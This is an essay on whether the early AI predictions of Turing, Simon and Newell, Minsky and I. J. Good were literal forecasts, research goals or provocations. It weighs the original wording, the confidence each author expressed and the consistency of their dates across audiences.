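# Did Turing, Simon and Minsky mean their dates? Literal and rhetorical readings of early AI predictions

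## The dated predictions and three ways to read them

Between 1950 and 1970, several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) predicted when thinking machines would arrive. The dates that people still quote come mostly from the British mathematician Alan Turing, from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and from Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All the deadlines have passed, and some of the predicted events happened decades late. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years after the prediction.

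Commentators often treat the dates as a warning about experts. The economics blog Conversable Economist, looking back at Simon and Newell in 2020, suggests that the people who know AI best may be so excited by its advances that they underrate what remains to be done. That lesson depends on the dates being real estimates. If Turing, Simon or Minsky offered a date as a target for research, or to make philosophers and psychologists take the subject seriously, then a missed date is much weaker evidence about how well experts forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the original statements for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether past errors should change its view of AI timelines. He concluded that AI hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the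 best-known predictions.

### The authors and their machines

In 1936 Turing worked out on paper how a single machine could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. By the time he published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), engineers had several digital computers running. The one at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, roughly 20 kilobytes. His forecast concerned the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He thought a machine would need to store about a billion binary digits to play it well, some 6,000 times Manchester's capacity, and he had almost no intelligent programs to extrapolate from.

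Simon came to computers from the study of organisations. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, he had worked on the limits of human decision-makers before he joined Newell and Cliff Shaw in writing the first heuristic programs. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing an answer. Newell had learned the idea from the mathematician George Polya as a physics freshman. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that he liked Polya enough to attend every class he taught, including the one on numerical integration.

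When Simon and Newell made their predictions in November 1957, they could cite a few working programs. Their own, written with Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another learned to tell an O from an A. One computer played a fair game of checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, one designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint. Speaking at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. He and Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made a broader prediction on his own in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), a 50-page book on management.

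Minsky was a mathematician who helped found MIT's AI laboratory. When he published his textbook *Computation* (1967), programs could play games and improve at them, handle some abstract mathematics, and deal with a few kinds of ordinary sentence. The journalist Brad Darrach profiled a robot at the Stanford Research Institute for *Life* magazine in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970). He reported that the robot's computer held a little over 7 million bits and could handle about 100 words of written English. He also quoted Minsky as predicting a machine as intelligent as an average human being within eight years, but Minsky denied saying this.

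| Year | Venue | Event | Horizon | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing, article in the philosophy journal *Mind* | Computers play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes | About 50 years | About 2000 |
| 1957 (printed 1958) | Simon and Newell, banquet speech, printed in *Operations Research* | A computer becomes world chess champion; a computer discovers and proves an important theorem; a computer writes music that critics value; most theories in psychology take the form of programs or qualitative statements | 10 years | November 1967 |
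| 1960 | Simon, book on management | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 20 years | 1980 |
| 1967 | Minsky, textbook | Researchers have substantially solved the problem of creating AI | A generation | About 1992 to 1997 |
| 1970 | Minsky as quoted by Darrach in *Life* (disputed) | A machine has the general intelligence of an average human being | 3 to 8 years | 1973 to 1978 |

Two of these deadlines involve a judgment. A generation has no fixed length, so the table uses 25 to 30 years. Simon's twenty years should be counted from the earlier book, but writers often credit the sentence to a later one, *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which would move the deadline to 1985. The two books are easy to confuse, and one online bibliography, *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*, lists them as a single work with two titles.

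### Forecast, goal or provocation

On the literal reading, the date is when the author expected the event to happen, so anyone can score the prediction as right or wrong. A passenger who texts from the train that she will be home at seven means it literally, and she is wrong if she arrives at half past seven.

On the programmatic reading, a dated prediction sets a goal for a research programme, or describes what researchers could achieve by then if enough of them worked on it. A couple in their thirties might similarly say they'll have the house paid off by fifty. They may well believe it, but mostly they are telling each other how they plan to spend their money.

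The provocative reading is that the author chose the date mainly to make an audience, such as philosophers or psychologists, take thinking machines seriously. In the same way, a parent who sees a sink full of dishes might tell a teenager that there will be mice by Friday without having any particular view about Friday.

These cases differ in what philosophers call the speech act, meaning what a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, promising, urging or teasing. The words alone often don't settle which act it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* article gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which a boss might use to predict, to command or to threaten. The content is the same each time, and only what philosophers call the force changes. Nobody doubts that Simon told a banquet hall "ten years", and most of the dispute over the early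 AI dates is about the force of such statements.

A shopping example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* article, illustrates the difference between a forecast and a goal. A man shops for groceries from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever goes into the cart. By the checkout, the two lists are identical. If both lists include butter but the cart has none, the detective has made an error and should cross the butter out, while the husband should go back and get it. A literal date is like an entry on the detective's list and is false if missed, whereas a missed programmatic date is more like the husband's missing butter, a sign that the work is unfinished.

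A programmatic date can therefore be sincere. According to the older article, a speaker is sincere when he has the state of mind that his speech act expresses, such as belief for an assertion or intention for a promise. A researcher who names a date as a goal is sincere if he intends to work towards it, even if he doesn't think success by then is likely.

### How sure a forecaster has to be

A literal forecaster needs some confidence, though less than critics tend to assume. In *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, Benton and Turri (2013) argue that to predict something is to express an expectation of it. They take expecting to mean having a higher credence (the probability a person privately gives to a claim) in the claim than in its negation, so a credence just above 50% is enough. On their view, guesses and conjectures commit a speaker to less. They also concede that people sometimes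 use "predict" more loosely. For example, before a basketball tournament with 64 or more teams, people "predict" a winner to which nobody would give even odds.

By this standard, Simon needed only to think each of the four events in his 1957 speech somewhat more likely than not by 1967 to be sincere. If he gave each one 60% and they were independent, he would have put the chance of getting all four at 0.6 to the fourth power, or about 13%. The joint figure ought to be higher, since all four relied on progress with the same sort of program. Still, he could have meant every prediction literally and expected to miss at least one. A missed deadline is therefore poor evidence that an author wasn't serious, and reading a prediction literally doesn't require assuming its author was certain.

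Forecasts are also harder to score when they are conditional, meaning that they predict something will happen if a stated condition holds, such as a given level of research effort. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made an unusually explicit conditional forecast in 1959, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The window runs from about 1972 to 1989. Suppose Good was 80% sure of the window given his condition, and 60% sure of the condition (both numbers are invented). He would then have given the brain a 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, chance of arriving inside the window. On these numbers, quoting the window without the condition would make it seem that Good expected something he thought slightly unlikely.

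Good's condition concerned only whether the thing would happen at all that century. Conditions on effort matter more for the programmatic reading, and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave a joking example in 1977. He told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. A forecast of this kind can be judged only if the effort was made, and it fails if the machine still didn't come.

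### Evidence that would separate the readings

Someone who expects an event in a given year should give roughly that year to every audience, so consistent dates favour the literal reading. Simon published two texts in 1960 that allow a small test, the book in the table and a chapter for a volume about the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the chapter at length. In it, Simon expected machines to be technically capable of replacing people in every function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". He also said that he would be surprised if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, and that eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace.

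These figures fit well with "any work" in twenty years, and they come in a sensible order, with problem-solving first and physical skills later. The volume's own horizon was 25 years, but Simon chose a shorter one. This is a weak test, though, because both texts were for readers interested in management. Agreement between a talk to sceptical psychologists and a letter to a colleague would be stronger evidence.

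What Simon did with the date seems to me more telling than its stability.

Simon used his prediction as a premise. He asked which jobs people would keep if it came true, and answered with the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even if machines are better at everything, people end up in the work where the machines' lead is smallest. This suggests he meant the date literally, since people rarely base an analysis of the future labour market on a date they picked for effect.

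Admissions of error also favour the literal reading, since only a forecast can be mistaken in that way. They deserve extra weight because they go against the author's interest. After a missed deadline, an author has a motive to recall that the date was only a goal or was meant in fun, so later claims of this kind need support from statements made before the deadline.

The best evidence for the programmatic reading is an original statement that makes the date conditional on effort, such as a certain number of researchers, amount of money and years of steady work. A stated goal is also evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But Moravec called this goal "then-plausible", and people seldom adopt a target they think hopeless. A programmatic date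 is therefore usually some evidence of what its author believed, though weaker evidence than a forecast.

If a researcher gave different dates to different audiences, that favours the provocative reading. Minsky's record fits this pattern only if a disputed quotation in *Life* is accurate. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In the 1967 textbook he allowed a generation, which is broadly consistent. *Life*, a picture magazine with a mass readership, then quoted him as predicting three to eight years, a far more startling date than he had given students. Minsky denied saying this, so the change may be the journalist's work, and the quotation is weak evidence for or against that reading.

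Dates can also shift innocently, as forecasters learn more over time. In 1962, Good predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any human intellect, for about 1994, give or take ten years. His target had moved 16 years later in eight years. That looks like honest revision, and it is a reason to compare what an author told different audiences within a year or two before comparing statements made a decade apart.

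None of these tests will always pick out a single reading, because a statement can be sincere and also meant to persuade. A train passenger who says "You're standing on my foot" is both reporting a fact and asking someone to move. An author might likewise expect a machine by a certain year and announce the year to provoke his opponents. For scoring, the date counts as his expectation if he would have given the same one to someone he had no wish to persuade, whatever else he wanted from it.

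Turing calls his fifty-year forecast a belief and says that hiding it would serve no useful purpose. In the same paragraph, he defends conjectures in general, as long as nobody presents them as proved facts, because "they suggest useful lines of research".

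## What the published wording commits the authors to

This defence of conjectures is the best support in Turing's article for the programmatic reading. If he published the date because conjectures suggest lines of research, perhaps he mainly wanted people to start work, and a miss would matter little. But the rest of his paragraph makes that hard to accept, because he begins it by offering to explain "my own beliefs in the matter" and writes "I believe" four times. His remark about conjectures explains why he printed a belief he couldn't prove, and he could still hold that belief while wanting it to prompt research.

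Calling the forecast a conjecture lowers the confidence it requires. On Benton and Turri's account, Turing could have offered a sincere conjecture with 40% confidence. But he calls the same statements both conjectures and beliefs, and a belief requires more than 40% confidence. His wording best fits someone who thought his forecast was more likely right than wrong and knew he had no proof.

### Turing's two forecasts

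Turing makes two forecasts in that paragraph, and either could come true without the other. He predicts that in about fifty years "it will be possible to programme computers" to be good at the imitation game. By his standard, an average interrogator who has asked questions for five minutes should tell the machine from the person at most 70% of the time. He also expects usage and educated opinion to have changed so much by the end of the century that one can speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

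People might well start to say that a computer is thinking whenever it is slow to respond, long before any machine could play the imitation game. Or a machine might play the game well while educated people still objected to the word "thinking". Turing also considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so his forecast about usage was only that people would say machines think and nobody would argue, not that machines would think.

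The 70% in Turing's prediction is the interrogator's success rate. It is easy to mistake for Turing's own confidence because forecasters now often attach a percentage to a date. An interrogator who tosses a coin to tell the two players apart will be right 50% of the time. Turing predicts that five minutes of questioning will raise that figure to no more than 70%, so the machine would fool its interrogators in at least 30 games out of 100. His words are compatible with a credence of 55% in this forecast, and also with 95%. Turing knew how to state probabilities, but he gives none for this forecast. Elsewhere in the article, he explains how a digital computer asked for the value of pi could pass for a less exact machine by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, and he gives a probability for each answer.

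The 70% mark may also be easier to reach than the standard at the start of Turing's article, where he asks whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine in the game as they do when telling a man from a woman. Suppose interrogators could pick out the woman only 60% of the time (an invented figure). A machine that held them to 70% correct identifications would fulfil the forecast but fall short of the opening standard. If Turing had mainly wanted to startle philosophers, he could have promised a machine as hard to detect as a person. He instead specified five minutes, an average interrogator and a fairly generous pass mark, which looks more like limiting the claim to what he believed.

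Turing also predicted only that the programming would be possible, so strictly he could be right even if nobody had done it by 2000. But in the last section of the article he writes that the only really satisfactory support for his view will come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". He had earlier sketched how the experiment could work, with a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they were right. The sentence about waiting is better evidence for the literal reading than all four uses of "I believe", because in it he invites readers to check his prediction with a particular test at a particular time.

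### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing admits that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he describes two of his analogies, which compare the mind to an atomic pile and to an onion, as "recitations tending to produce belief". He is acknowledging that he wants to persuade people, which gives the provocative reading some support. But the analogies are about whether a machine could have anything like a mind, not when this would happen.

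Turing next makes his only calculation involving years, starting from storage capacity. Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ranged from 10 billion to a million billion binary digits. Turing favoured the lower values and thought that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking, and most of the rest for visual memories. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion digits to play the imitation game satisfactorily, at least against a blind man. For comparison, he puts the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion digits.

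Turing wanted a store a hundred times larger than the 10 million digits engineers could already have built, and he thought they would probably supply it. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was to write the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he concluded that about sixty people working steadily "through the fifty years" might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

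The sum is easy to redo. At a thousand digits a day, one programmer who never takes a day off writes 365,000 digits a year. A billion digits would take that person about 2,740 years. Spread over fifty years, this is work for 55 people, which Turing seems to have rounded up to sixty:

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits.

With weekends and holidays off, at 250 working days a year, the team would need to be eighty.

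Turing's date can't have come from this calculation. The calculation gives the total amount of labour, about 2,740 years of it, which a team can spread over any period. The job would take 274 programmers ten years, or 27 programmers a century. Turing had to choose a number of years to get a number of workers, and he used the fifty he had announced thirteen pages earlier. The result may have reassured him that fifty years was feasible.

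Turing's answer of sixty programmers is a partial check on his date. A single institution could employ that many people. If the answer had been 60,000, fifty years would have looked foolish in 1950, when very few people could program at all. The calculation therefore makes fifty years more believable, but it is no reason to prefer fifty to thirty or eighty, and Turing gives no other reason for the number anywhere in the article.

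Turing's sentence about the sixty workers also has the form of a research plan, with a team of a stated size working steadily for a stated time. Just before the storage figures, he asks what steps people should take now "if the experiment is to be successful", which is a question about a research programme. But rather than recommend hiring sixty programmers, he remarks that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposes writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which people would then educate. He guesses that the education would take about as much work as a human child's, and he reports having taught one such machine a few things, by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a real success. He gives no date for this plan, and the date in his stated belief doesn't depend on anyone adopting it.

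### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell chose a more formal verb than Turing, who reported a belief. According to the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, Simon told the operations researchers in 1957, "I am willing to make the following predictions". He set a ten-year limit for all of them and repeated "within ten years" in each of the four items. Simon was explicitly predicting, a speech act that Benton and Turri tie to a credence above 50%. People say "willing" when they know they are taking a risk, so the word shows that Simon was ready to go on record, but not how confident he was.

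The "I" in the speech is Simon, but Newell probably shares the commitment. When the two printed the speech, they described its content as joint work and explained the arrangement with a line from Genesis about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands.

Simon bases the predictions on recent developments and on how fast research was moving. These are a forecaster's reasons. Someone announcing a goal would be more likely to explain who was going to do the work and how. Each of the four predictions also extends something that Simon had just told the audience a computer could do:

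| Predicted by November 1967 | What a computer could already do, according to the speech | Words that leave room for argument |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Several knew the rudiments of chess, and one played a fair game of checkers | "unless the rules bar it from competition" |
| An important new theorem | One found proofs of theorems | "important" |
| Music that critics value | One composed counterpoint that "a competent judge" found "aesthetically interesting" | "considerable aesthetic value" |
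| Most psychological theories as programs | The theorem program also helped to predict how people solve problems | "or of qualitative statements" |

The predictions in the table require very different amounts of progress. Getting from one competent judge to a number of critics looks like a short step, while getting from the rudiments of chess to the world title is an enormous one. It would be strange to expect both in the same year, but "within ten years" sets only an outer limit, so Simon could consistently have expected the music in three years and the chess in nine. Still, ten is a round number, and the few existing programs, most of them only a year or two old, were a poor basis for estimating the speed of progress. They gave him thin grounds, but some grounds, for expecting something to happen. Simon himself called his claims about what computers could already do "very strong assertions".

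None of the four predictions depends on money or effort. The only explicit condition is Simon's, that the rules of chess don't bar the computer from competing. It could be a joke, implying that only a ban could stop the machine. It is also what a careful person would add after considering how a computer could win the title, since organisers would have to let it enter. Simon predicted that a computer would be champion, which requires more than playing well enough to beat the champion. Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games in 1997 but didn't become champion. Under Simon's wording, if computers were banned, the prediction would be neither right nor wrong, however well they played.

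People quote the psychology prediction in a shorter and a longer version. Conversable Economist's version ends at "qualitative statements". In that form the prediction is almost certain to come true, since most psychological theories, including Freud's, are already qualitative statements. Other writers quote a longer ending, which limits these to statements about the characteristics of computer programs. Under the longer wording, a psychologist doesn't have to write any code, but the theory still has to describe the mind as some kind of program. That test is still generous, because the theory that short-term memory has a fixed number of slots could arguably pass it. But Freud's theories would fail it, which removes the suspicion that Simon had given himself a prediction that couldn't fail.

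Simon sets no date for the broadest claim in the speech, that the range of problems machines can handle will match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by this, but takes it as optimism about the next few decades. If Simon had picked his dates for effect, he would probably have dated this claim, since a machine with the range of the human mind is a far bigger promise than a chess champion. He dated only the narrower events, for which he had a program to point to. He also told the audience that he did not aim "to surprise or shock" them. Speakers seldom say that unless they expect some shock, so the remark is weak evidence about his motives, but his choice of what to date is consistent with it.

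### "Any work that a man can do"

Writers usually quote Simon's 1960 sentence without the surrounding text. AGIRecord, a website that scores AI predictions, quotes only the claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Muehlhauser reproduces a longer passage, in which that sentence begins with "Technologically" and the next begins with "Economically". Simon is distinguishing what machines will be able to do from what employers will find worthwhile to have them do.

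On the economic side, he expects people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings. His examples are some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some problem-solving that has no set procedure, and services that require meeting face to face. Overall, he expects people to be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that does it.

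Given this context, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. Comparative advantage alone doesn't justify that doubt. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or clear two loads of rubble, while a person can check ten invoices or clear one load. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clear a load, it could check 50 invoices, while a person could check only ten. A firm with a limited number of machines therefore gets more done if it puts people on the rubble. Simon could have meant "any work" literally and still have predicted plenty of jobs for bulldozer drivers.

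Two details of the wording do count in Muehlhauser's favour. Simon writes of "machines" in the plural, so his sentence could be true if each job had its own machine and none of them had general intelligence. And "somewhat less involved" is a very mild description of a workplace in which machines can do everything. Perhaps Simon expected the machines to be expensive, or perhaps he meant "any work" loosely. Either way, given this passage, the evidence against him is that some jobs in 1980 could not be done by any machine at any price, not that people still had jobs.

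Simon also hedges his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about technology. He says that his account of which jobs would survive rests on "armchair analysis" and that he has no time to go through it in detail. The book appeared in a series called the Ford Distinguished Lectures, which may explain the remark about time. He writes without hedging that machines "will be capable", "as I have argued earlier". He presumably trusted the forecast about technology more, since he described only the one about jobs as armchair work.

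Simon's other text from that year, the chapter on the corporation of 1985 that Langlois discusses, supports the same reading. Simon lists the advantages that people had kept up to 1960, starting with the use of the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem-solver, followed by the senses, hands and legs. When he describes the situation twenty years on, people still have an advantage in rough surroundings, but in problem-solving they keep it only for "some kinds". One would expect this change from someone who really thought that machines were about to catch up in problem-solving.

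The sentence is usually dated to 1965, which is five years too late, apparently because of a reissue. According to a library catalogue's note on the 1977 revised edition of Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*, the 1965 edition was titled *The Shape of Automation*. That edition had 111 pages, more than twice as many as the original, so Simon evidently added a good deal. Readers who met the sentence there would naturally date it to 1965, as AGIRecord does.

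Whether Simon wrote the forecast in 1960 or 1965 matters for judging his sincerity, even though five years make little difference to a forecast that missed by decades. By 1965, eight of the ten years he had allowed for a chess champion had passed. Issuing a new and much bolder forecast then would have made him look stubborn, or uninterested in whether his dates came true. In 1960 only three years had passed, and he had little reason yet to doubt himself. Reprinting an old sentence also commits an author to less than writing a new one. Few authors update every "within twenty years" for a new edition, and if Simon had meant the twenty years to start in 1965, he would have been admitting that five years of work had brought the goal no closer.

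### Minsky's generation

People often quote Minsky's 1967 forecast as saying that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be substantially solved. Muehlhauser gives the full sentence, which also includes, between "generation" and "the problem", the words "I am convinced" and a forecast that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

"I am convinced" is the strongest expression of confidence in any of the four texts, and it implies a probability well above even odds. Minsky's remarks at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser also quotes, suggest that he chose such words with some care rather than out of habit. He said "although I doubt it" before suggesting that an IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, might with more memory be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He said "I should bet" that the same machine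 could learn to read printed letters faster than a person, and that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime. He had these weaker expressions available, so when he wrote "I am convinced" and "will", he was claiming to be nearly sure. Omitting "I am convinced" makes the forecast look more like a slogan and removes the best evidence in the book that he meant it.

What he was nearly sure of is less clear. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who sat on the 1961 panel, had already complained to Minsky about this: "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Six years later, "a generation" was only a partial answer. It most naturally means the time between parents and children, 25 or 30 years. Computer people also talked about generations of machines, as the mathematician Claude Shannon did at the 1961 panel, and in that sense the deadline would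 fall within a few years. But Minsky doesn't write "a generation of computers", and the family sense fits better with the "lifetime" of 1961. Even so, the deadline would be 1987 if a generation is 20 years and 2002 if it is 35.

"Substantially" is looser still. A house is substantially finished when the owners can move in, even if some doors need paint. Minsky comes closest to giving a test for that stage in his forecast about compartments of intellect, which the short version leaves out. He has just listed some of these compartments, including games, abstract mathematics and ordinary language, but he doesn't say how well a machine has to perform before a compartment falls within its realm. One could argue that he was roughly on time if a program only has to do something useful in each area, but he was decades too early if it has to match a capable adult. He may even have meant that researchers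 would understand the principles and that the engineering could follow later, since people often call a problem solved before anyone has built the solution.

The wording therefore supports the literal reading of Minsky's attitude, but it makes the prediction hard to score. He also doesn't make the date depend on effort or funding. The sentence appears on the second page of the textbook, where authors commonly tell students why a subject is worth their time. A wish to excite students could explain the vagueness, but it explains "I am convinced" less well, because "I expect" would have excited them just as much.

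### An estimate with odds

The three can be faulted for leaving out probabilities, since at least one of their contemporaries gave them. I. J. Good lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, thirteen months after the banquet speech, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The lecture was mostly about machines modelled on nerve cells, but near the end Good discussed how much money people should spend on artificial brains. To decide that, he said, one has to "guess the probability of various degrees of success".

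Good's guess of twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, sets a central date and a range of about 13 to 30 years. The range extends ten years on the late side and not quite seven on the early side, which is sensible because a project can be delayed indefinitely but can finish only so early. He also separated when it would happen from whether it would, and called success within the century only "odds on", a betting term for anything better than an even chance.

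He also gave reasons for doubt and for optimism. One reason for doubt was the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used. He was more optimistic because he thought that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, that engineers could select designs intelligently whereas evolution had worked blindly, and that programs on ordinary computers had already had "some limited success". He allowed that making life from chemicals might be easier than making a brain.

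Good's estimate also has gaps. He doesn't say how likely the brain was to arrive within the 13 to 30 years, so the factor of one and a half could mark a range with roughly even odds or something close to an outer limit. "Really useful" is about as vague as Minsky's "substantially". Still, his words show that he thought failure in the whole century quite possible, and that a brain in 1965 would have come earlier than he expected. The wording Turing, Simon and Minsky used reveals less about what they expected. Good offered only "my own guess", but he was clearer than Minsky, who was "convinced" yet left both the date and the event open to argument.

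Good was not quite alone in showing his uncertainty. In a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider passed on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. He reckoned this left perhaps 15 years in which people and computers would do their best work as partners, and added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". So a writer around 1960 could give a margin of error with a prediction about AI, even a very wide one, without putting readers off.

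Turing, Simon and Minsky could also have said how likely they thought their predictions were, as Good did. Their bare dates made them sound surer than they may have been, but that doesn't show they were insincere. Most people who expect something by a certain year just name the year. Good had two unusual reasons to give a probability: it was his subject, and he was discussing a budget, where a 20% chance justifies less spending than an 80% chance.

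## Turing's other dates and his aims in the British debate

In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Turing came nearer to giving odds than he had in *Mind*. He had also told a newspaper in 1946 what he expected of computers, and he returned to the subject in a 1952 radio discussion. His deadlines range from 1976 to 2052 or later. Giving such different dates might mean that he took none of them very seriously, unless he was predicting different things.

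### What Turing told the press and the BBC

In the autumn of 1946, Turing was designing a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, at the National Physical Laboratory. *The Daily Telegraph* interviewed him and the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree, and printed its report on 7 November. According to the report, which Bernardo Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*, Turing foresaw a time, "possibly in 30 years", when asking the machine a question would be as easy as asking a man.

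The reporter was paraphrasing, and Turing may not have meant an intelligent machine. In 1946, somebody had to turn a problem into a long list of instructions before a computer could answer it. Hartree told the newspaper that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing may have been disagreeing with that and predicting that people would one day just type in a question. A machine that accepts questions in English could still give answers that nobody would mistake for a person's. The word "possibly" also makes the prediction weak, since people will call an event possible when they give it a 20% chance.

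The BBC broadcast Turing's talk on 15 May 1951, seven months after his article appeared in *Mind*. It was one of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow radio service. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, gives an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical Third Programme broadcast, with an unusually large share of academics and artists. He also notes that the speakers, except for Turing, repeatedly assured listeners that computers were not turning into "electronic brains".

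In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing thinks it "probable" that at the end of the century people will be able to program a machine to answer questions so well that it will be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine is answering. He pictures something like an oral examination, but with everything typed. He adds, "This only represents my opinion; there is plenty of room for others."

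"Probable" means more than 50%, and a speaker who was almost certain would normally choose a stronger word. The rest of the talk is no more confident. Turing is only "inclined to believe" that anyone will find the right program. He compares the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to put down. He says researchers know very little about how to proceed and have "nothing worth putting before a jury".

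Near the end of the talk, Turing gives a second, much vaguer date for when machines might think more intelligently than people. He says that if this happens at all, it will almost certainly be within the next millennium, and he calls the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". This was his best chance to frighten his audience of 90,000, and a nearer date would have been more alarming.

The last date comes from a discussion that the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast twice that month. Turing spoke with the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught him at Cambridge, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the programme in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. About 100,000 people heard Turing say that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance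 in his test with "no questions barred", a condition Newman had put to him. The four speakers were reading from a script and had each revised their parts before the broadcast, Turing most of all, so the hundred years was probably not a slip of the tongue.

| Occasion | Audience | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1946, *Daily Telegraph* | Newspaper readers | Asking a machine a question is as easy as asking a man | Possibly 1976 |
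| October 1950, *Mind* | Philosophers | An average interrogator is right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 |
| May 1951, BBC talk | About 90,000 listeners | Telling a machine's typed answers from a man's is "extremely difficult" | Probably 2000 |
| May 1951, same talk | The same listeners | Machines think more intelligently than people | Almost certainly by about 2951, if ever |
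| January 1952, BBC discussion | About 100,000 listeners | A machine stands any chance with no questions barred | 2052 at the earliest |

Unlike the others, the date Turing gave in 1952 is a lower limit. He would be wrong if a machine did well in his test before 2052, but not if it took longer.

### Whether the dates conflict

If Turing was dating the same event in 1950 and 1952, he postponed it by at least 52 years within fifteen months. Even I. J. Good postponed his dates far more slowly, and Turing would have had to learn something very discouraging in that time.

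The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers on computing, has a simpler explanation, which is that the dates refer to different achievements. In HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, he writes that Turing expected a machine to fool 30% of judges in five-minute conversations by 2000, but did not expect one to pass the test itself before 2050. Copeland was responding to the organisers of a London contest, who announced in June 2014 that a chatbot had passed the test by fooling a third of its judges in conversations of that length. He argued that they had mistaken Turing's forecast of progress for the pass mark.

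The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, draws the same distinction. He calls the 1950 task "a test much simpler than the Test", and suggests that one could argue that Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had managed it some 35 years early. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions and adding stock phrases.

A long examination is much harder for a machine to pass than a five-minute one. Against a machine that only just fulfilled the 1950 forecast, an interrogator would be right 70% of the time after five minutes. If she had 55 minutes, enough for eleven rounds, and went with the majority of her verdicts, she would be right about 92% of the time if the rounds were independent. Real rounds wouldn't be independent, because the same trick might fool her every time, or she might get to know the machine's habits.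 But a machine that was good enough for 2000 could easily fail a long examination, so Turing could consistently have expected a machine to pass the short test in fifty years and the long one in more than a hundred.

The 1951 talk fits this explanation less well. "Extremely difficult to guess" sounds like a harder standard than a 70% limit, and Turing compares the questioning to an oral examination, which in *Mind* he had described as a way to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Yet he still gives the end of the century as his date. He was probably giving a loose version of the forecast in *Mind*. The talk has no pass mark or time limit, details that a speaker might well leave out on the radio, and Jones observes that Turing also used the word "thinking" more freely there than in print. But he may have expected something close to the full test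 by 2000 and changed his mind over the next eight months.

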